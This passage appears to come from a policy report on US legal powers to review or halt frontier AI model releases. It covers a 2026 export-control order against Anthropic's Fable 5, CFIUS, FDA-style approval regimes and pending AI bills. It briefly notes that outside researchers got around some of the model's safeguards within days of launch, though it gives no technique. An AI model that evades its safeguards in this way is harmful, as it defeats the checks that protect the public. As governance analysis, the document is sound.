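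In November BIS addressed remote access to chips through a public rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a license requirement for advanced chips used in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other listed countries. The requirement applies to the chips, which are physical exports. Because the rule does not depend on treating a remote user's session as an export, it does little to support the theory behind the June order.

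The government could also argue that it was controlling the model's answers. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer might be technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. A company might need a license to email that information to a foreign buyer, and the law need not treat it differently because a model wrote it. The 2014 opinion leaves some room for this argument. It found no export of software when customers used a program remotely, but added that "there may be export of technology".

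That theory would support a narrow order better than a total ban. Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking tools, and the letter restricted the models without mentioning their answers. To justify cutting off every foreign customer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The company and the government disagreed about how strong those filters were.

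Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. He also thinks it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, and the essay accepts in a footnote that access to weights is probably a release. Together, their arguments support a control on weights, and perhaps on certain answers, but give little support to an order that shut out ordinary foreign customers.

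### Other gaps in the legal basis

Section 4817 appears to require steps that the department may have skipped. The secretary's power to impose controls applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which calls for a process involving several departments and a period for public comment, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. An interim control can come before the final rules, but it is harder to read the statute as letting the secretary skip identifying the technology altogether.

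Four House members, two from each party, raised this problem on June 18. They asked Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the process, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether rival models with similar abilities had faced the same evaluation. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

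At the July hearing, Kessler said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said the Departments of State, Defense and Energy help review license applications but do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. His answer may be a good one under section 744.22(b), which requires no such review, but it does not address section 4817, under which an interagency process identifies the technology before the secretary controls it.

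The choice of section 744.22(b) created a different problem, because the rule concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet the order covered a Canadian programmer as fully as a Chinese military officer. The department could argue that a narrower order would fail because a hostile agency can open an account through a friendly country. Mayer Brown thought Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using this rule against every foreign person regardless of country.

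Congress also put a potentially important limit in section 4817. The secretary may not use the section to control technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which includes an exemption for "informational materials" such as books, films and news. The Harvard Law Review essay treats that exemption as a limit on the president's emergency economic powers that export regulations lack, but section 4817 applies it to controls under that section too. A company would still have to persuade a judge that a model or its answers are informational materials, and the exemption does not protect some items the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons.

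### Why a court may never decide

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or ignores required procedures. Congress removed most of that recourse for export controls in 50 U.S.C. 4821 (GovInfo), which exempts the department's work under the 2018 law from the Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. Anthropic therefore could not have used the Act to argue that Lutnick acted without explanation or treated its competitors more favorably.

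A company can still bring a constitutional claim, or argue that the department acted beyond any power Congress gave it. Judges rarely accept the second argument. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. A debatable reading of "release" might not meet that test. The ban on controlling informational materials could help a challenger more, because it is a specific prohibition.

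The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web (2026)). It argued that the order exceeded the export-control statute and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion could point to a written federal order as the cause of its loss, unlike a customer who suspects informal pressure. The department withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge with nothing to vacate.

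Anthropic did not join the case. It was negotiating with the officials who could restore its models, and in its June 12 statement it called the order a "misunderstanding". Even with good legal arguments, a company in that position may reasonably prefer settling in three weeks to winning in court after a year.

### How much the export power can block

The June order came closer to meeting the five-part test than the voluntary arrangements do. It had a statutory basis, a named official made the decision, and serving a foreign customer without a license could lead to prosecution, with up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation under the 2018 law. The order still failed as a release gate because it applied to only one developer and set no standard that Anthropic could meet to get a license.

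BIS could send a similar letter before a model's launch if officials knew about the model. Section 744.22(b) doesn't limit the power to items already on sale. If government testers found a serious danger in an unreleased model, the department could tell the developer that every foreign user needed a license, and a company that couldn't sort its customers by nationality would have to postpone the launch. The legal objections would be the same as in June.

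A developer could weaken this power by checking customers' identities. If it could reliably identify citizens and permanent residents, it could launch the model for them while it waited for a license. The law gives BIS no general authority over an American company's sale to an American customer, and the June order worked as a shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell these customers from everyone else. However, this approach would be costly and unpopular, and it would shut out many people who live and work in the United States.

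Kessler has suggested that the department might use the power again. Asked in July how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers don't follow the path in Executive Order 14409, and that the industry now knows this. In that public testimony, a senior official connected the voluntary review to a legal penalty, which is stronger evidence of pressure than anything in OpenAI's public account of the GPT-5.6 launch. But he testified after the launch, so his words can't explain why OpenAI agreed to limit it.

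The department could also write a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category in the export lists, numbered 0Y521, with published technical limits so that all developers would know which models need a license. This would treat companies more equally than private letters do and would come closer to requiring approval before release than anything now in force. It would still not cover sales to Americans, and the department would need a sound answer on whether remote access is an export.

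### Four other powers

Other federal laws can pressure a developer or compel it to act, but none meets every part of the test.

| Power | What it could compel | Main failure under the five-part test |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports about a model, or priority for government orders | Release stays lawful without approval |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An end to dealings with specified foreign persons or countries | No general coverage of releases to Americans |
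| Federal Trade Commission Act | Answers to the agency's questions, or a halt to an unlawful practice if a court agrees | No duty to submit a model before release |
| Government purchasing rules | Conditions on what the government and its contractors buy | No coverage of developers that do not sell to the government |

The Defense Production Act allows control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the material is scarce and essential to national defense, among other conditions. An official who tried to use this power to "allocate" a model away from the public would struggle to show that the model is scarce, because a company can copy it at almost no cost.

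President Biden used the Act's power to gather information in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing certain powerful models. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. If a test showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the order still did not forbid the company to release it.

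In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. A future president could probably restore the reporting requirement without Congress if the Act were still in force. However, a company might argue that a law about defense production does not cover models built for ordinary customers.

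The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury Department uses the Act to impose sanctions, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. The government could therefore forbid American companies from serving particular foreign users without arguing that anything was "released".

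The Act's exemption for informational materials is a serious obstacle to anything broader. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use the Act to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, partly because users share videos and other informational materials through the app. An AI company would cite those rulings, and the government would answer that the Treasury has long applied the exemption only to works that already exist, whereas a model writes each answer on request.

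The Supreme Court's tariff ruling in *Learning Resources* is less of an obstacle to a ban on foreign access. The Act does not mention tariffs, but it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions. The ruling would matter more if a president claimed that the Act let him license models for American users, because judges would look for clear authorization from Congress.

By statute, the FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The commission can also order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect a violation. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers.

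The commission has occasionally removed a model from use. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Both cases concerned how a company had already treated people.

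In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and the company agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the commission set that order aside because it no longer thought the complaint showed a violation. A commission that takes this view would have trouble arguing that a developer breaks the law merely by releasing a model that criminals might misuse.

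The government can also use its buying power. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A developer can sell agencies a version that complies and keep selling a different one to everyone else, or give up the federal business.

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that the dispute led to separate cases in federal courts in Washington and California. The harm from such a label can extend beyond one lost contract because it can push military contractors to drop the supplier. This gives officials considerable influence over a company that depends on those customers. Anthropic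 still launched Fable 5 to the public months later, and the label did not make that launch unlawful.

### Stopping one model and reviewing every model

The June stop order was possible only because Amazon's researchers found a weakness within three days of the launch and the government heard about it. If they had found it a month later or told nobody, Fable 5 would have stayed online longer. When officials know nothing or can't decide, a model that is already public stays public, whereas a release gate without an automatic deadline would keep an unreleased model off the market.

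The two powers also burden different groups. The June order affected one company and customers who had begun to rely on its models. Competitors kept selling their models, and according to Anthropic's tests, some of these could do what had alarmed the government. A review of every frontier model would hold all developers to the same requirement and spare customers a sudden shutdown, but it would also delay models that turn out to be harmless.

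Even if the government reviewed models before release, it would still need the power to stop them afterward. Government testers in the United States and Britain examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, as part of what Anthropic described as thousands of hours of testing, but Amazon's researchers still found a way around some of them within days. A government that could only block models before release would have had no lawful way to respond.

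## How agencies that approve products before sale compare

No statute covers the release of AI models, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to rely on an export rule to stop Fable 5. Congress has written such statutes for many other products, and they follow three main designs. Under prior approval, a product stays off the market until an agency approves it. Under notice and waiting, a company tells the agency its plans and may proceed after a set period unless the agency objects. Under self-certification, the maker certifies that its product meets the rules, and the agency can demand a recall later. A release gate can take either of the first two forms, while a recall is closer to a stop order.

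The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) resembles the Super Intelligence Force in its makeup, but it can delay a private deal.

### Prior approval: drugs, reactors and aircraft

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section (21 U.S.C. 355) forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The maker must submit full reports of its studies on the drug's safety and effectiveness, along with the ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA then has 180 days, or longer if the maker agrees, to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. If the agency misses the deadline, the drug remains illegal to sell, and the company's main recourse is to ask a court to order a decision.

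The burden of proof stays with a drug's maker even after approval. In *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973), a company had sold drugs containing citrus bioflavonoid for years. According to Justia's copy of the decision, the company submitted no "adequate and well controlled investigations" to show that they worked, and the FDA withdrew its approvals without having to prove that the drugs were ineffective.

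In practice, the FDA works to review-time targets it has negotiated with the industry, which pays fees to fund the reviews. Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates* puts the targets for novel drugs at 12 months from receipt, or eight for priority cases. The median review time for novel drugs approved in 2024 was 11.7 months, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. The FDA met or exceeded eight of its ten review goals in fiscal 2025. It can complete a review on time without approving the drug. In the first review cycle, it approved only 56% of the standard applications filed in fiscal 2023.

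Under the original 1938 drug law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the government objected. In 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. Meanwhile the company had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring FDA approval before sale and proof that a drug works.

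Current law still uses notice and waiting for human trials, which come before approval. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it sends the FDA its plans, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The thalidomide tablets show why that stage needs its own rule, and the same reasoning supports counting trusted partners' access to an AI model as a release.

The FDA can also act after approval. The Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), a copy of the drug law with later amendments, allows immediate suspension of an approval if a drug poses "an imminent hazard to the public health". A company that sells an unapproved drug risks seizure of the drug, an injunction and criminal prosecution.

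Companies also need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to operate a commercial nuclear reactor. Under the Atomic Energy Act, they must show that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. The commission has a budget of a little under $1 billion a year and recovers most of it in fees. It took about six years to certify the first design from NuScale, a maker of small reactors, but approved a larger version in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application. That month President Trump ordered the commission to adopt deadlines of no more than 18 months for reviewing new reactors, but a company would still need a license to operate a reactor if the commission missed its deadline.

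The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new type of aircraft by issuing a type certificate, which a maker gets by showing that the design meets the agency's safety standards. The FAA says the process can take five to nine years. An application for a large airliner is normally valid for five years, and a maker that needs longer may have to meet newer standards.

The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. That saves the government from hiring thousands of engineers, but the agency then depends on what the company tells it. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the FAA had not fully understood the flight-control software involved. Congress tightened supervision of these employees in 2020. A federal office that relied on AI developers to test their own models would run the same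 risk, and it would have far less engineering experience to draw on.

### Notice and waiting: mergers and chemicals

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department. In 2026, this generally applied to deals worth more than $133.9 million. The companies usually wait 30 days. If either agency wants to investigate further, it asks for more documents, and the wait continues until 30 days after the companies have supplied them. The deal can close when the waiting period ends.

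To stop a merger, the government has to persuade a judge that the deal may substantially lessen competition. The burden of proof is therefore on the agency, the reverse of the rule for drugs. This suits mergers because most are harmless, and the agencies ask for more documents in only a few percent of cases. Companies can still be fined more than $50,000 a day for closing a deal before the review ends.

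Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts producing a new chemical. Until 2016, it could start when that period ended if the EPA had not acted, so production could go ahead because the agency lacked the staff or data to act.

The 2016 amendments require the EPA to make a finding about every new chemical before production starts. Production may begin if the agency finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. If it finds a risk, or has too little information to judge, it must restrict or forbid the chemical. If the EPA misses the 90-day deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but it still has to decide, and the company has to wait until it does. Reviews have often run well past the deadline, and manufacturers complain that the delays keep newer and safer chemicals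 off the market.

The 90-day deadline once limited how long the government could delay a chemical, but it is now a target that the EPA can miss with little consequence for itself. For a testing office as small as CAISI, the choice between a firm limit and a target would matter more than the number of days.

### Self-certification and recall: cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes safety standards for parts such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify that each vehicle meets them. NHTSA does not approve new cars before sale, but it tests some after they go on sale. It can also investigate defects that no standard covers, and order a recall if it can show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk.

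The manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. This rule works badly when a company is slow to acknowledge a defect internally. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, a fault some of its engineers had known about for roughly a decade. The company's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths.

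| Product | Statute | Who carries the burden | Clock | If the agency misses the clock | Penalty for breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 21 U.S.C. 355 | The maker | 180 days in law, often about a year in practice | The drug stays off the market | Seizure, injunction, prosecution |
| Reactors | 42 U.S.C. 2131 | The applicant | 18 months at most, under the 2025 order | The reactor cannot operate | Fines, and up to ten years in prison if willful |
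| Aircraft types | 49 U.S.C. 44704 | The maker | No fixed limit on the agency | The aircraft cannot enter service | Civil penalties, grounding |
| Large mergers | 15 U.S.C. 18a | The government, in court | 30 days, or longer after a request for documents | The deal can close | More than $50,000 a day |
| New chemicals | 15 U.S.C. 2604 | The EPA must make a finding, but missing data count against the maker | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Production still has to wait | Civil penalties for each day, prosecution if willful |
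| Cars | 49 U.S.C. 30115 and 30118 | The agency | None before sale | Sales continue | More than $130 million for a related series of violations |

The designs would have led to different results for Heron, the invented model whose testers asked for another month on day 40. Under prior approval, the testers would not have approved it. Under a merger-style rule, officials would have had to demand more information before the period ended and then win in court. Under the rule for cars, the company would have launched Heron on schedule, and the government would have needed proof of a defect to have it withdrawn.

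### How the foreign-investment committee gained its power

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS in 1975 through *Executive Order 11858* (National Archives), which directed the committee to monitor the effects of foreign investment, coordinate federal policy, review investments with major implications for the national interest, and consider whether new laws were needed. It could not block any investment. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment, CFIUS, and Homeland Security* reports that the committee met infrequently and kept a low profile for its first 13 years.

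In the 1980s, Japanese companies were buying American firms, and members of Congress worried that the government could not stop a harmful sale. *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment* (Jackson 2013) explains that blocking a sale would have required the president to declare a national emergency or regulators to find a violation of some other law, such as antitrust. Officials looking for a way to stop an AI model in 2026 had a similar problem.

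In 1988, Congress passed the Exon-Florio provision, which lets the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security. An early draft also covered threats to "essential commerce", but Congress dropped the phrase after the Reagan administration objected that it would stretch national security to cover ordinary economic worries. The provision did not mention the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). It gave the power to the president, which allowed Reagan to delegate the reviews to the committee.

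Congress wrote the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States into the statute in 2007. A 2018 law lengthened the committee's first review from 30 days to 45 and let it suspend a deal on its own, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*. These provisions are now in section 721 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4565).

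The Super Intelligence Force is roughly where CFIUS was in 1975, and CFIUS needed an act of Congress to get any further.

### Filing a deal and waiting for an answer

The treasury secretary chairs CFIUS. The other voting members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and State, and from two White House offices, one for trade and one for science. The director of national intelligence analyzes the threat from each deal but has no vote, which is meant to keep intelligence separate from policy.

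Most filings are voluntary. Companies can send a full notice or a short form called a declaration, which the committee assesses within 30 days. A declaration is mandatory for some investments in companies that make critical technologies and for some deals that give a foreign government a substantial interest in a sensitive American business. Companies must send mandatory declarations at least 30 days before closing, so those deals have a waiting period.

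The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4565* (2018) sets the timetable for a full notice:

1. The committee reviews the deal for up to 45 days, starting when its chair accepts the notice.
2. If concerns remain, it investigates for up to 45 more days, plus another 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
3. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to announce a decision.

The statutory maximum is therefore 120 days, but a case can take longer. Companies usually send a draft first, and the time spent revising it does not count. Deadlines also pause whenever Congress fails to fund the government. CFIUS reports that these lapses paused deadlines for more than 120 days in total.

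Companies can also withdraw a notice, with the committee's permission, and refile it to restart the clock. They often do so because the committee has found a risk and they need time to negotiate a solution. The share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Treasury Department's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* states that the committee completed 100% of its reviews on time in 2024, but a refiled deal could count as on time in both rounds.

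| CFIUS cases filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations assessed | 140 |
| Declarations cleared | 92 |
| Full notices | 207 |
| Notices that went to an investigation | 114 |
| Notices cleared with a security agreement or order | 15 |
| Notices withdrawn and refiled | 51 |
| Notices withdrawn and abandoned | 10 |
| Notices that led to a presidential prohibition | 2 |

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) cleared 67% of deals within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when the clock was paused. Treasury had the equivalent of 138 full-time staff for this work in fiscal 2026. The committee's budget was $46.3 million, more than four times CAISI's $10 million, to handle a few hundred transactions. It expected to recover $21 million of its budget through fees.

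Companies file voluntarily because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor," meaning the government will not reopen it unless, for example, someone lied or broke a security agreement. A deal without that protection stays open to challenge indefinitely. Filing does not guarantee this protection. Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* notes that in 11 cases in 2025, the committee told companies it could not reach a conclusion from a declaration, which left them without safe harbor.

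CFIUS offers protection to companies that come forward, and backs the offer with a power that Congress expressly granted. This incentive could also work for AI, but the review under Executive Order 14409 gives developers no such protection.

The committee also has to look for unreported deals. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in nine. An AI regulator would find the best-known developers easily but would need a similar effort to find a new company or a model trained quietly abroad.

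### Holding up a deal and blocking it

During a review, the committee can suspend a proposed deal that may pose a risk to national security. If the deal has already closed, the committee can instead impose temporary conditions, such as keeping the new owner away from sensitive technology. It used such interim measures for two of the notices filed in 2025. It must base a suspension or condition on a written analysis of the threat, the weakness it could exploit and the consequences.

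Most disputes end in a negotiated agreement. A buyer may promise to keep certain data in the United States, let the government approve a security officer, or get permission before sharing designs. CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of such conditions at the end of 2025. If no agreement would remove the risk, the companies usually abandon the deal, so the president rarely has to decide.

The statute lets the president suspend or prohibit a deal only if he finds "credible evidence" that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens national security, and that other laws, apart from the emergency-powers act, are inadequate. The attorney general can then ask a court to enforce the order. Failing to make a mandatory filing can cost a company $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

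Courts can review the process behind the president's decision, but not the decision itself or his findings. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had to give up wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond.

The president can also undo deals long after they close. In July 2025 Trump ordered a Hong Kong-based company to sell Jupiter Systems, an American business it had bought in February 2020, according to Mondaq's *Suirui International Ordered to Divest from Jupiter Systems*. In January 2026 he ordered HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up chip businesses it had bought from Emcore in April 2024. HieFo had not reported the purchase, and the team that searches for unreported deals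 found it, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026).

The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* shows how much a divestment order can require. HieFo had 180 days to sell, but it had to stop giving outsiders access to the technology immediately. It also had to certify its compliance every week and allow inspections. It could not complete a sale until it had named the buyer to CFIUS and 30 days had passed without an objection. It then had to certify that it had transferred or destroyed all the intellectual property, including copies.

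The committee can use any of these powers only when a transaction involves a foreign person, and its conditions must address a risk arising from that transaction. If a foreign fund bought a large stake in an American AI developer, the committee could bar the fund from accessing the developer's model weights, but it could not stop the developer from selling a model to Americans just because the model was good at hacking.

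### An agency that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 staff and investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships and other transport. It can demand evidence, including testimony under oath, and it publishes its findings. It cannot ground an aircraft, order a recall or fine anyone. The transportation secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days but may refuse to carry them out.

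The National Transportation Safety Board's advice can still lead to changes because other agencies have the power to act on it. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In March, the board called for limits on a stretch of helicopter route close to Reagan National Airport's runways, and the Federal Aviation Administration closed that stretch within days.

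CAISI lacks much of what makes the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) effective, though it is sometimes described as a possible NTSB for AI. Congress created the NTSB by statute, gave it subpoena power and made it independent of the Transportation Department. CAISI has none of these, and its reports do not go to a regulator with general power over AI models.

### The agencies against the five-part test

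The table applies the five requirements of a release gate to each body's own field, and to AI models in CAISSI's case.

| Body | Does a law cover the company and product? | Must the company submit it? | Does an official decide by a legal standard? | Is going ahead unlawful until approval or a deadline? | Can a court penalize an early start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (new drugs) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
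| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FAA (aircraft types) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EPA (new chemicals) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FTC and Justice Department (mergers) | Yes | Yes | Partly; they decide whether to sue, and a judge rules | Yes | Yes |
| CFIUS | Foreign investment only | For some deals | Yes, with the final decision left to the president | For mandatory filings and suspended deals | Yes |
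| NHTSA (cars) | Yes | No | Only after sale | No | No, only for breaking a standard or recall duty |
| NTSB | Only for investigations | No | No, it recommends | No | No |
| CAISSI | No | No | No, it tests and advises | No | No |

### Where the product analogy fails

A drug is still the same molecule five years after approval, but a developer can change how a model behaves in a week by training it further, rewriting its hidden instructions or connecting it to new tools. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July with a new filter that changed which requests the product would answer. If every such change needed approval, the agency would be reviewing the same product all year, but if only the first version did, customers could soon be using something the agency had not reviewed.

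The FDA requires approval for major changes in how a company makes a drug, but accepts a notice or an annual report for smaller ones. Since 2022, it has also been able to approve medical device makers' plans for future software updates in advance. That works well for a program that looks for tumors on scans, because testers can check each update against scans with known answers. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of tasks to test, and a small change made for one purpose can affect its behavior on other tasks.

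Copying makes an open-weight model hard to recall because nobody has a record of who holds the copies. A car recall can reach most owners because manufacturers and states keep records of who has which car. The HieFo order could require the destruction of copies because the government knew which company held them. A model on the developer's own servers, however, is easier to withdraw than a car, since some recalled cars stay on the road for years without repair.

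Product tests also assume that users won't try to make the product more dangerous. A drug trial, for example, measures how patients respond to a known dose. But one determined user of an AI model may get past its safeguards with a technique that testers missed, then share it. The people harmed may never have used the model. Even an approval based on careful testing could go out of date when someone publishes a new technique.

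A long review is also a bigger problem for AI models. DeepSeek was only about eight months behind in the May evaluation, so an American model that had to wait as long as the median new drug might face a rival with similar abilities, free to download, before the review ended. The FDA can refuse an unapproved drug at the border, but downloaded models don't go through customs.

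## What a statute would have to contain

Congress has made drug companies, reactor owners and merging firms wait for government review before going ahead, but none of the main AI bills of 2025 and 2026 would require this of every frontier developer. Most would make companies document their safety work, and the toughest would let the commerce secretary stop a model in an emergency. The bills nonetheless include many of the provisions that a release gate would need, such as rules on which models are covered and how a company could appeal.

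### The main proposals

| Proposal | Could an official refuse a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | No, if the developer cooperates with testing | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | No | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Only by emergency order, under the July text | In House committees; summary of an update released in November |
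| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) | No | Introduced in the House in 2025, not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | Only in an emergency, according to its sponsors | Outline released in November |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill bars a developer from deploying a model unless the developer takes part in an Energy Department testing program and gives the department whatever material it requests. A developer that did both could lawfully release a model that had failed every test. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis from an AI safety research group, describes a duty to disclose information before deployment. That description is more accurate than the one in Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval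 framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), which reported that developers could not deploy a model to consumers until it met the bill's safety criteria.

The program could still lead to licensing. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended "licensing requirements". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That regulation would require another act of Congress, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the bill since its referral to committee.

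In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Developers would not need anyone's approval to release a model, but a court could order a company that broke these rules to comply, which might delay a launch.

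Obernolte introduced a narrower successor in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the update would make two main changes, setting a federal minimum for AI regulation and adding a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor on its own. Neither change would require approval before a model is released.

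H.R. 6356, which the Congressional Research Service cites as a bill that would mandate evaluation before deployment, is a civil-rights bill about algorithms that help decide matters such as hiring, housing and credit. The company would arrange the evaluation and report the results to the FTC, but the product would not need FTC approval. A model that was dangerous only because it was good at hacking would fall outside the bill's main subject.

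### Which models the law covers

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the July FRONTIER Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company can calculate that figure before training starts, so it knows early whether the law would apply. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Neither bill makes the threshold easy to adjust. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise it but not lower it, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require Congress to pass a joint resolution for any new definition.

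A threshold based on what a model can do would address the real concern more directly, but someone would have to test the model before anyone knew whether the law covered it. Congress could use computing power to determine which developers must submit a model, and tests of the model's abilities to determine whether they may release it.

A statute can spare small firms the cost of compliance by basing its requirements on company size. The July FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new frontier model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and annual audits. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. Because these two tiers depend on revenue as well as spending, a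 laboratory could spend $5 billion on training and still avoid the audits if its revenue were $50 million or less.

The statute also has to define "release". The Hawley–Blumenthal definition covers any access outside the developer's custody, including publication of a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That exemption allows outside testing before launch, but a company might describe an early-access program for customers as an evaluation.

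### Which body decides

| Type of body | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Office in a department | It can start quickly, with the department's lawyers and staff. | The department's head can overrule it. |
| New agency with one head | It has a single mission, and one person is responsible. | It takes time to build, and one appointee can change its direction. |
| Independent commission | Several members have to vote, which makes favoritism harder. | It is slow in an emergency. |

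The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put its testing program in the Energy Department, which runs national laboratories with powerful supercomputers and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. This official would write the rules and license the verifiers, but only the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order, and the secretary would not have to follow the under secretary's advice.

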